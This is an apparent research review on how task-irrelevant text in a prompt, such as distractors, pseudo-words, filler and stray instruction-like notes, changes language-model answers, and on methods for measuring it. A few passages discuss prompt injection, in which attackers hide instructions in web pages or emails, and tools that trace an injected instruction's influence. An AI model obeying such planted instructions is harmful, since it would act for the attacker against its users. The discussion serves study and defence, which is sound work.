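# Reliance on task-irrelevant context as an early signal of capability and failure in language models

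## What is task-irrelevant context, and when would reliance on it count as an early signal?

Task-irrelevant context is text in a language model's prompt that has no bearing on the correct answer. The prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, which ordinarily includes retrieved documents, search results, earlier conversation and the output of other programs as well as a question. Much of this material is irrelevant to the question but can still change the answer. In *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) showed that an earlier generation of models could fill in a blank using a fact given earlier in the text, but did so less reliably when there were distracting sentences nearby. Most later work treats this effect as a defect to repair, but measuring its strength early in training or in a small model could also help developers predict what a later model will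 do well or badly.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added an irrelevant remark to a grade-school math problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The added remark was that five of Sunday's kiwis were a little smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both treated this description as a reason to subtract 5 from Sunday's 88. They made no arithmetic errors, but answered 185 instead of 190.

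### The removal test

Researchers usually call a piece of text task-irrelevant if deleting it would not change the correct answer. Deleting it may well change the model's answer, and they aim to measure that change.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the test by hand. They generated tens of thousands of variants of 100 maths problems, each with one inserted sentence, and checked that the insertions did not change the standard solution. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. The inserted sentence relates Jessica's age twenty years ago to that of Claire's father, but Jessica is 24 with or without it. Artificial problems allow a firmer guarantee. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses iGSM, a program that builds each word problem from a graph of which quantities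 depend on which. Any stated quantity outside the part of the graph leading to the answer is irrelevant by construction, so no one has to judge its relevance.

Factual questions need an extra condition, because their correct answers depend on the world and not on the prompt. Removing the sentence "Germany's capital city is Berlin" doesn't change the correct answer to a question about Germany's capital, yet the sentence is clearly relevant because it states that answer. Researchers therefore also require that the text supply no evidence about the answer; *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-evidential context". Some cases are still hard to classify. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian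 being the main language of Russia was placed in front, the top continuations shifted to Spanish. That sentence contains nothing about Argentina, but it does show what sort of answer is expected.

A deeper weakness of the test is that a reader may reasonably assume any added detail matters. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be relevant, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that people presume an act of communication is worth the effort of processing. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) sets out both principles. Someone who mentions five undersized kiwis just before asking for a count may be hinting that the small ones should be left out.

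*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, examined how much of the apparent distraction is reasonable reading of this kind. It used one model to write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 problems and another, GPT-5.5, to sort the 945 usable results. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. It kept one about a discount for buying 50 or more items, in a problem where the purchase was smaller. It rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which on most readings does change the score. The clauses it kept barely lowered accuracy.

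That seriously challenges the older results, but the audit's results depend on which model does the auditing. A second auditing model kept 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only weakly (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the same clauses mislead both the auditor and the models under test, the auditor will also throw out distractors that are fair but hard. The kiwi remark is a borderline case. *DIMSUM* (2025), which annotates how the statements in a problem relate to one another, labels it as background to Sunday's picking, meaning that it is part of the story but not a step in the calculation.

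Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, describe an irrelevant clause as one that adds nothing "a competent reasoner should use". The word "should" makes irrelevance a matter of judgement, and no definition seems likely to avoid that. They address this in practice by pairing each distracting clause with a neutral control that has the same length and the same numbers. Comparing the two separates the effect of the distracting content from the effect of a longer problem.

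### Five kinds of irrelevant text

Niu and colleagues point out that "irrelevant" covers very different kinds of text. A prompt that asks which continent Greece is in might first include a remark about the footballer Messi, the statement that Japan is in Asia, or a grammatical sentence that means nothing. None of these contains the answer, but one might expect the mention of Asia to mislead a model much more than the mention of Messi. Five kinds of irrelevant context recur in the research.

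Meaningless strings have no content, so any effect they have on a model's answer does not come from suggesting a wrong one. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) made such strings from pseudo-words of three to eight random lowercase letters, discarding any that were common English words.

Unrelated true statements make sense but have nothing to do with the task. For example, Niu and colleagues placed "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" before a question about the colour of mangoes. Randomly chosen web pages serve the same purpose but are longer.

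On-topic distractors, such as the five small kiwis, share people, objects or subject matter with the question, which makes them plausible but wrong material for an answer. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) built others by surrounding a maths problem with problems on the same topic that call for a different operation. They found that added text harms performance most when it competes with the information the model needs.

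Instruction-like text looks like a command but comes from the material, not from the user. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, give the examples of an editor's "(revise this paragraph)" left in a draft and a stray "Output as JSON" copied from a software interface. Nobody planted these to cause harm, whereas in prompt injection an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping a model will follow them. The removal test needs a small adjustment here, since deleting the text may change the correct output but must not change the task. A model translating the draft, for example, should translate the editor's note along with everything else, so deleting the note changes the correct translation, but the task is still to translate the draft.

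Filler tokens come between the question and the answer. They are a row of dots or the numbers from 1 upwards, and they are the same for every question. Like the pseudo-words, they contain no information about the question, but they raise accuracy in some recent models. A gain from filler and a loss from distractors are different phenomena, and a finding about one does not apply to the other.

False statements about the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", fall outside all five because they bear on the answer. Researchers usually study them as knowledge conflict.

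### How a language model processes a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. If token *i* has logit *zᵢ*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so when one token's logit falls by 1.1 and another's stays the same, the odds of the first relative to the second fall by a factor of exp(1.1), or about three.

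Logits show the influence of context even when the final answer does not change. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", Kukreja and colleagues report that adding "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, while adding "Calculator" lowers it by only 0.2. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8, presumably because the sentence works as an example of the task.

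Attention lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens. In the models discussed here, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so irrelevant text at the start of a prompt can affect how the model processes every word of the question. However, the model cannot use filler at the start to work on a question that has not yet appeared. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reasoned that filler in that position should therefore not help. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this in *Reading Between the Dots* and found that accuracy rose only when the filler came between the question and the answer.

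A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and ranges from about a hundred million in small research models to a trillion or more in the largest. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then post-train it to act as an assistant, typically using examples of good responses, comparisons between better and worse ones, and rewards for answers that a program can check. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. A few developers, including the makers of the open OLMo models, publish these, which lets outsiders trace how a trait develops over a single training run.

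Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. Later tokens can draw on each step. The model can use these steps to discard an irrelevant detail, but it can also write down a mistake and build on it, as o1-mini did with the kiwis. Results with and without written reasoning are therefore not interchangeable.

### Three claims about prediction

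Reliance on irrelevant context could be an early signal of three separate things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| What reliance would predict | Early measurement | Later outcome | What a forecaster already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Influence of irrelevant text at an early checkpoint or in a small model | Accuracy on harder tasks at a later checkpoint or in a larger model | Present accuracy, model size, amount of training |
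| Brittleness | How far irrelevant text shifts the answers to individual questions | Failures when the wording or setting of a task changes in ways that should not matter | Present accuracy, and the model's uncertainty about each question |
| Susceptibility to distraction and prompt injection | Response to harmless irrelevant text | How often stray text or planted instructions divert the model in use | Present accuracy, and scores on tests of instruction-following |

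The last column is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose *R* is a model's reliance on irrelevant context today, *A* is its accuracy today, and *Y* is the outcome months or billions of training tokens later. *R* is a leading signal if it changes before *Y* does, and if *A* and *R* together predict *Y* better than *A* alone on models that weren't used to fit the forecast. A correlation between *R* and *Y* is not nearly enough, because nearly everything about a language model changes during training, so almost any two measurements will correlate across checkpoints.

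Zhang and colleagues found that sensitivity to irrelevant text rose gradually, along with accuracy, during the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion parameters. The accuracy curve already showed the model's progress, so the rise in sensitivity was not an early signal of it. Part of that rise may also be arithmetic, since a model that gets almost everything wrong has few correct answers to lose. Zhang and colleagues caution against the same floor effect in fully trained models. GPT-4.1 looks very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but its accuracy there is 3.8% before any irrelevant text is added.

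Reliance might still add information beyond accuracy. Gupta and colleagues borrow a distinction from the psychology of learning between intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, and extraneous load, the difficulty that comes from how the task is presented. Accuracy reflects both. Two models may each score 70%, one because it cannot do the harder problems and the other because irrelevant context makes it fail problems it could otherwise solve. They would probably respond differently to more training or a cleaner prompt, and measuring reliance might tell them apart.

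Treating susceptibility as an early signal risks circularity. A model distracted by one set of irrelevant sentences will very likely be distracted by a similar set, so showing this only measures the same trait twice. The claim is more interesting when the early measurement and the later outcome differ in kind, for instance when a model's response to random web pages predicts whether it will obey a command that an attacker has hidden in an email. That prediction could easily fail, because attackers choose their wording to succeed and developers train models specifically to resist them.

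### Why the capability claim could run either way

More reliance on task-irrelevant context should predict more brittleness and susceptibility, but it is unclear whether it should predict more or less capability.

A stronger model may be better at ignoring irrelevant context. If it represents the problem correctly, it can ignore the detail about the small kiwis, so reliance should fall as ability rises. Mirzadeh and colleagues reasoned similarly when they took the kiwi error as a sign that models match patterns and do not reason. On this view, low reliance early in training would be the promising sign.

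But a stronger model may also draw more from everything in its prompt. Large models are useful largely because they can pick up a task from a few examples or a passing hint, but this ability includes no built-in way to distinguish intended hints from incidental text. It helps in the Argentina example and hurts in the kiwi example. If so, *high* reliance could be the promising sign, at least for some kinds of text.

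Both things seem to happen. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, an overlapping team, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters and measured how much a word's appearance in the context raised its logit. As models grew, this boost shrank to about a quarter of its size for false statements about the question but more than doubled for random words. These models are small by current standards and had no post-training as assistants, so the pattern may not extend to today's largest systems. Su and colleagues nonetheless find something similar with instruction-like text in the newer Qwen3 family, where larger models more often acted on stray notes when they answered without written reasoning. They attribute this to over-interpretation, in which small models process the document as one flat block, while large ones infer a structure in it and mistake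 an editor's aside for an instruction.

Filler is a further complication because the influence of this meaningless text is a benefit and plausibly a sign of new ability. An overall score for reliance on irrelevant context would average all of these kinds of text together, and could stay flat while reliance on one kind rose and reliance on another fell. Anyone using reliance to forecast capability has to specify the kind of text and the expected direction of change before looking at the results, since otherwise either a rise or a fall could be taken as confirmation.

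## How is the influence of irrelevant context measured?

The most direct way to measure the influence of irrelevant text is to run a model with and without it and compare the results. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it gives a single figure for all the added text. Other methods divide the influence among parts of the prompt or trace it inside the model, and they can give very different results for the same prompt.

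### Comparing outputs

Zhang and colleagues build their measures from the model's chance of answering each question correctly. Let *sᵢ₀* be that chance for question *i* with nothing added, and *sᵢⱼ* the chance when irrelevant context *j* comes before the question. With *M* different contexts, the change on question *i* is

Δᵢ = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *sᵢⱼ* − *sᵢ₀*

Averaging Δᵢ over all *N* questions gives the average change, Δ. Instability (INS) averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction:

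INS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) averages the change Δᵢ over the *K*% of questions where it is lowest (usually 10%), then reverses the sign so that a larger WTD means a larger loss.

Suppose irrelevant context changes the chance of a correct answer on four questions by +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The average change is 0, so a benchmark score would look stable. However, INS is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 25%, and WTD on the worst quarter, here a single question, is 50%.

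Some effects can also cancel out in INS, because it takes the absolute value of Δᵢ, which is already an average over contexts. If one context raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, that question adds nothing to INS.

Sampling noise is a bigger difficulty. For commercial models, Zhang and colleagues estimated each chance by drawing 20 answers without added context and 20 with it, two for each of ten contexts. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time whatever the context, two batches of 20 answers will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average through luck. INS counts that difference as instability, and WTD is distorted more because it picks out the questions most affected by bad luck.

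To estimate this noise floor, they simulated an experiment in which context has no effect. For each question, they used bootstrapping to draw a fake baseline and ten fake context groups from the same no-context answers. They calculated INS and WTD on the fake data, averaged the results over 1,000 rounds, and subtracted these averages from the observed scores. The correction removed about half of GPT-5.5's raw WTD of 20.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

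The correction probably removes slightly too much. When context has a large real effect on a question, noise is about as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so it adds little to the absolute value, but the correction still subtracts the same amount. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cleaner method for WTD, which uses half of the answers to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. This method gave higher figures than the noise correction in 31 of 32 combinations of model and test.

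INS and WTD also depend on both the model and the kind of context. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of pseudo-words were almost uncorrelated with those caused by 10,000 tokens (*r* = 0.08), so two studies that use different lengths may be measuring failures on different questions.

### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

The effect of irrelevant context on the probability of a correct answer depends on the starting probability. The log-odds of a correct answer are log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is its probability. Lowering the log-odds by 0.4 reduces a probability of 50% to about 40%, but reduces one of 95% only to about 93%. Two models that are equally sensitive on the log-odds scale can therefore have quite different INS scores if one is more accurate. This matters for any comparison across training, because accuracy changes throughout.

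Logits avoid some of this problem, but as Kukreja and colleagues point out, the right answer's probability can fall without any change in its logit. Suppose the only possible answers are "Berlin", which is right and has a logit of 2, and "Munich", which has a logit of 0. Berlin's probability is then 88%. If irrelevant text raises Munich's logit to 1 without changing Berlin's, Berlin's probability falls to 73%. A researcher who recorded only Berlin's logit would miss this change. Its probability would show the change, but not whether Berlin's logit had fallen or Munich's had risen.

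*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, which equals the difference between their logits. Some commercial services provide these log-probabilities. At the time of the study, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family did not provide them, so outsiders had to rely on repeated sampling, which is noisy.

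### Attribution by deletion

Leave-one-out attribution applies the removal test to one part of the prompt at a time. The researcher deletes a sentence, reruns the model, and records how far the log-probability of a chosen output falls. A positive score means the sentence made that output more likely. The sign of the score can depend on which output is chosen. In the kiwi problem, the remark about small kiwis should score positively for the model's wrong answer of 185 and negatively for the correct answer of 190.

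*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what caused a response from what supports it as evidence. A sentence that a model misread may have caused its answer without supporting it. Measuring reliance on irrelevant context requires finding what caused the response, and the citations a model writes to support its own claims are not a substitute for that.

Leave-one-out needs one run for the full prompt and another for every part. ContextCite reduces the cost in four steps:

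1. Make random versions of the context, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
2. Record the probability of the original response under each version, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that pushes most sentences' weights to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as the attribution scores.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method works well because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. That assumption is less safe for irrelevant text, which may affect the response through many small influences. The penalty tends to set such small influences to zero.

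*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by reusing stored computation, scoring large blocks before the sentences inside them, and using a smaller model in place of the target. This substitution would be a poor choice for studying how reliance on context changes with model size, because it assumes that models of different sizes respond to context similarly. Chlenski and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models on the effects of deleting sentences, with a median *r*² of 0.45 across pairs drawn from eleven models.

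In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the first of these methods with a proven bound on its error. Their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations regardless of prompt length. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the combined effects of removing several tokens to shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability. It also requires a way to switch a token partly off, and there is no agreed way to do this. They gradually masked attention to the token, and tested this approach on a model with one billion parameters.

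### Shapley values and gradients

Deleting one part at a time fails when parts duplicate each other. If two sentences both state the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging the difference a part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. Here each sentence gets half the credit, because it makes a difference only when it is added before the other.

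Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every combination of tokens, and a prompt with *p* tokens has 2 to the power *p* combinations. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) estimates the values for language models from a random sample of about 2*p* combinations. Many of the sampled prompts are fragments that no user would write, so the scores partly reflect how the model handles broken text.

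*TokenSHAP* (2024) compares attribution methods by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether each method gives them low importance. This test is reasonable if random words have no effect, but Zhang and colleagues showed that pseudo-words shift answers. A method that always gave such words low scores would be wrong when they change the answer, which is the case of interest here.

Gradient methods ask how the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They are fast, but a tiny change can be a bad guide to deletion: a model that is almost certain of its answer may barely respond to a nudge and still fail without the sentence. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *x₀* to the real input *x*. For component *i* it calculates

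*Aᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x₀ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x₀* + α(*x* − *x₀*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

and in theory the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x₀*), the whole difference between the two outputs. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that this failed in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The selection changed along the path and left a large part of the difference unexplained.

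### The irrelevant-context share

Any of these methods can produce an irrelevant-context share. If *aᵢ* is the attribution to part *i*, then

share = Σ |*aᵢ*| over irrelevant parts / Σ |*aᵢ*| over all parts

Suppose the relevant text contributes +2.0 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and two irrelevant sentences contribute +0.5 and −0.5. The net effect of the irrelevant text is zero, but its share is (0.5 + 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5), or one third. As in INS, taking absolute values stops opposite influences from cancelling out, but it also means the share doesn't distinguish help from harm.

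The share looks like a property of the model, but several choices by the researcher affect it.

The most obvious confounder is length, because irrelevant text makes up a larger share of the total influence when there is more of it. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has an absolute influence of 0.05 and the relevant text has a total of 2.0. Ten irrelevant sentences add up to 0.5, or 20% of the total influence, while a hundred make up 71%, even though the model is no more sensitive to any one of them. Estimation errors add up in the same way, because any error in the score of a sentence with no influence increases its absolute value.

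The share also depends on how the researcher divides the text. If the researcher treats the two irrelevant sentences in the first example as one passage, and their effects are additive, deleting the passage changes nothing and the share drops from a third to zero. Finer divisions also make scores less consistent. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement between models fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

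The result also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the missing text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace it with nothing, which also shortens the prompt. Suppose that swapping each irrelevant sentence for a neutral one of equal length gave scores of +0.1 and −0.1. The irrelevant share would fall from a third to 0.2/2.2, or 9%, so most of the original share would have come from the presence of extra text rather than its content. Integrated Gradients often uses a baseline of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

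The researcher must also decide which parts of the input can receive attribution. As a model writes a long answer, its earlier words become part of the input. Nguyen ran a mixture-of-experts model on 120 factual questions and found that these words received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question. Excluding them from the total would by itself raise the question's share to about 35%.

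The most serious problem for forecasting is that attribution scores depend on what the model already knows. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a sentence stating a fact can score near zero if the model learned that fact in training, because it can answer without the sentence. They compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, on a base model and a fine-tuned copy. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the base model's ranking of passages and the fine-tuned copy's ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

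This can produce a false trend. If the relevant text's score falls from 2.0 to 0.5 as a model learns more facts, and the two irrelevant sentences stay at +0.5 and −0.5, the share doubles from one third to two thirds even though the model's response to irrelevant text hasn't changed. A plot of the share over training should therefore also show the numerator, preferably on problems whose answers depend entirely on the prompt.

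When a model writes out its reasoning, the influence of irrelevant context can be estimated roughly by counting how often the model mentions it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts the attributes that a model mentions while reasoning about an image and calculates what fraction belong to distracting objects. Accuracy stayed above 97% when the fraction was below 20%, and fell almost to zero when it passed 50%. The relationship is striking, but the fraction is a late signal, because a model that is mostly describing the wrong object has already gone wrong.

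### Attention weights and attention sinks

One possible measure is the share of a model's attention that goes to irrelevant tokens. Each attention head gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so adding up the weights on irrelevant tokens gives their share without extra runs. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small Qwen3 reasoning model gave distractors much more attention in problems it got wrong than in problems it got right. The attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have returned to the distractors because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

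Attention generally predicts the effect of deleting text poorly. Chlenski and colleagues compared the two on yes/no questions about short passages. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across open models, with a median *r*² of 0.90, but one model's attention explained only about 0.5% of the variation in another's deletion effects. Differences between the models can't explain this low figure, because their deletion effects agreed with an *r*² of 0.40. The method of combining attention heads also matters, since attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, had almost no correlation with a simple average.

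This is partly because a token's weight is only one of two factors that determine how much it contributes to a head's output. The output is the sum of each token's weight multiplied by its value vector, which carries the token's content. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. Another token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is more than twice as long even though the token's weight is a quarter as large.

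Attention sinks are an extreme case of high attention with little influence. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token attracts heavy attention but has an unusually small value vector. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with no useful token to attend to can put its attention on the first token with little effect on its output. Sinks form largely regardless of content. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink, compared with 99% for ordinary text.

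Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps and saw attention sinks emerge early, between steps 1,000 and 2,000, then strengthen. As the first token's share of attention grows, the share left for all other text shrinks. Attention to irrelevant text could therefore fall over those checkpoints only because the model was learning to use a sink, and someone tracking it could wrongly conclude that the model was learning to ignore distractors.

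Comparisons between model sizes have the same problem. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 73% at 70 billion parameters and 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues report 99% for the similar Llama 3 8B, mainly, it seems, because they counted any head above 0.3. They also found sinks in a model with only 14 million parameters, and sinks did not consistently strengthen with size. Of the five families they compared, only Pythia had clearly stronger sinks in its larger models.

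Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange, which keeps the tokens' representations from becoming too alike in a deep model or a long prompt. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the model if they had removed the special marker at the start, which serves as the sink. Strong sinks might therefore go with less sensitivity to irrelevant text, though a paragraph of distractors is a much larger change than one word.

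Other design and training choices also affect a model's attention sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on texts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but strong ones at longer lengths, although the models predicted text about equally well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that dividing the same attention capacity into fewer, larger heads strengthens sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), adding a gate that can turn down a head's output eliminated them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that this change reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Two models could therefore handle irrelevant text equally well but have very different attention shares.

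Position can cause a further error. Barbero and colleagues found that models trained without a fixed start marker use whatever token comes first as the attention sink. If a researcher puts irrelevant text at the front of such a model's prompt, the first word of that text may collect most of the attention because of its position.

Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights helps with these problems, but attention still doesn't measure the context's effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, a successor to ContextCite that learns how much weight to give each attention head by testing which heads predict the results of random deletions. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a similar method trained on leave-one-out results. Once trained, AT2 needs no runs beyond the original one. However, the learned head weights are specific to one model, so comparing checkpoints would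 presumably require new ones for each.

### Intervening on internal activations

Deletion establishes that a sentence mattered, but not where in the model its influence acted. Activation patching investigates this by running the model on two prompts, one with the irrelevant text and one without. The researcher copies selected internal values from the clean run into the other run and checks how much of the original output returns:

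recovery = (patched logit − distracted logit) / (clean logit − distracted logit)

If irrelevant text lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1 and a patch restores 0.66 of that, the recovery is 60%.

Kukreja and colleagues patched the outputs of middle-layer attention heads at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Across five models of up to eight billion parameters, this recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads from reading the irrelevant text directly raised the logit by at most 0.17. The irrelevant text evidently changed the heads' outputs by some route other than direct reading, so an attention measure taken at the answer position would have missed most of the effect.

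Some internal measures take less compute than causal ones and are easy to mistake for them. Direct logit attribution calculates how far an attention head's output points towards a given answer. Kukreja and colleagues use it to find candidate heads, but caution that it measures alignment and not the effect of an intervention. Later layers may cancel or amplify what a head contributes.

The size of an internal disturbance can also mislead, because irrelevant text can shift a model's internal state a long way without changing its answer. The log-odds between two answers depend on only one direction in the model's final representation, so the effect of a deletion is the size of the movement multiplied by its alignment with that direction. Chlenski and colleagues found that the size of the movement was strongly correlated across open models (a median *r*² of 0.84), but its alignment was only weakly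 correlated (0.20).

Patching requires access to the model's weights and a matching clean prompt, and the recovery depends on which values the researcher copies. A patch with high recovery can also remove the benefit of useful context. The patch that Kukreja and colleagues used on the middle layers removed 45% to 87% of the benefit when the added text stated the answer.

### Matching the measure to the claim

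The best early measurement for the claim about capability is how much each kind of irrelevant text, measured separately, changes the log-odds of right versus wrong answers. This can detect an influence at early checkpoints, where accuracy is too close to guessing for INS or WTD to be informative. An irrelevant-context share could be reported alongside it if the length, divisions and baseline stay fixed. Attention share is unsuitable because attention sinks change with training and model design.

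INS and WTD suit the claim about brittleness because it concerns failures on individual questions, which an average would hide. Both measures need the noise correction, and researchers should keep the individual Δᵢ values so they can check whether the same questions later fail under a different kind of change.

Measuring susceptibility requires testing whether the added text makes the model more likely to give the particular wrong answer, or take the particular action, that the text suggests. INS would count any other error the same way. Deletion methods can then identify the responsible passage. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite ranked the injected instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. Because it identifies the instruction after the attack has worked, it is better suited to recording the later outcome than to predicting it. Activation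 patching could test whether harmless distractors and injected instructions act through the same parts of a model. If they do, there would be a reason to expect a model's response to one to predict its response to the other.

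## How does irrelevant context change an answer inside the model?

Irrelevant text can change an answer in at least three ways. The model may copy words from it, the text may compete with relevant material for attention, or the extra length alone may make the task harder. These effects can change independently, so a model could become less prone to copying during training and still do worse on long prompts.

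The evidence for some routes comes from experiments that change something inside the model. For others, it comes only from maps of the model's attention, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats as a source of hypotheses.

### Copying from the context

Niu and colleagues found that language models give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, an effect they named contextual entrainment. For a token *t*, they measured

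Δ(*t*) = logit of *t* with the context − logit of *t* without it

for both the correct answer and a distractor that appears in the context. They used four types of context, which Kukreja and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "The capital of Germany is":

| Type | Context placed before the prompt | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Related | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris |
| Irrelevant | The water is warm. | warm |
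| Random | Calculator. | Calculator |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich |

Unlike the Munich sentence, Niu and colleagues' false statements were about a different subject from the question. For example, a claim that bananas are green inside came before a question about mangoes.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word gained 4.0 logits on average from a single appearance before the question. Distractors gained 4.9 in irrelevant statements and 4.1 in related ones. A gain of 4 logits multiplies a token's odds against an unaffected token by about 55, but most of these words start with such low probabilities that they remain very unlikely answers. Related distractors are more likely to mislead the model because they start with a higher probability, not because copying boosts them more. Their average probability rose from 0.5% to about 3%, while that of the random word rose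 from 0.03% to 0.35%.

Meaning has some effect on copying. The false statement "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia", even though the question was about Greece.

Researchers already knew about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a prompt contains "A B" and later "A" again, these heads raise the probability of "B". Contextual entrainment doesn't require the second "A". The logit of "Calculator" rises even though nothing in the question matches the text around that word.

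### The heads that control copying

To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero. They then used gradient descent, the method that trains the model itself, to find the switch settings that minimised

distractor logit − correct logit + λ × (fraction of heads switched off)

The last term keeps the set of heads small. They tested the chosen heads on facts that the search had not used.

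For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across 15 kinds of fact, the fraction ranged from 2.9% to 10.7%.

Switching off the 36 heads removed most of the copying. The distractor city's average rank among all possible next tokens was 1,757 without any context and 38 with it. With the context kept but the heads off, its rank fell back to 1,290. In one example, the prompt included the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth in the original model, but 53rd and 68th with the heads off.

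However, these changes affected only the answers ranked below the top one. In the capital-city test, the correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 even with the distractor present and every head working. The experiment shows that these heads control copying, but the model gave essentially no wrong answers to correct.

Most other abilities remained largely intact. When an answer counted as correct if it was among the top three tokens, arithmetic accuracy stayed at 100%, and accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by at most 3 percentage points. Recall of other facts changed more. When only the top token counted, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the languages of countries rose from 37% to 60%. Niu and colleagues consider this stricter score unreliable because some questions have several acceptable answers.

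The search also selects a different set of heads when it is repeated. Five repeat runs for capital cities selected between 60 and 96 heads each, and any two runs shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that either had selected. That overlap is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but the differences between runs suggest that different groups of heads can do the same job.

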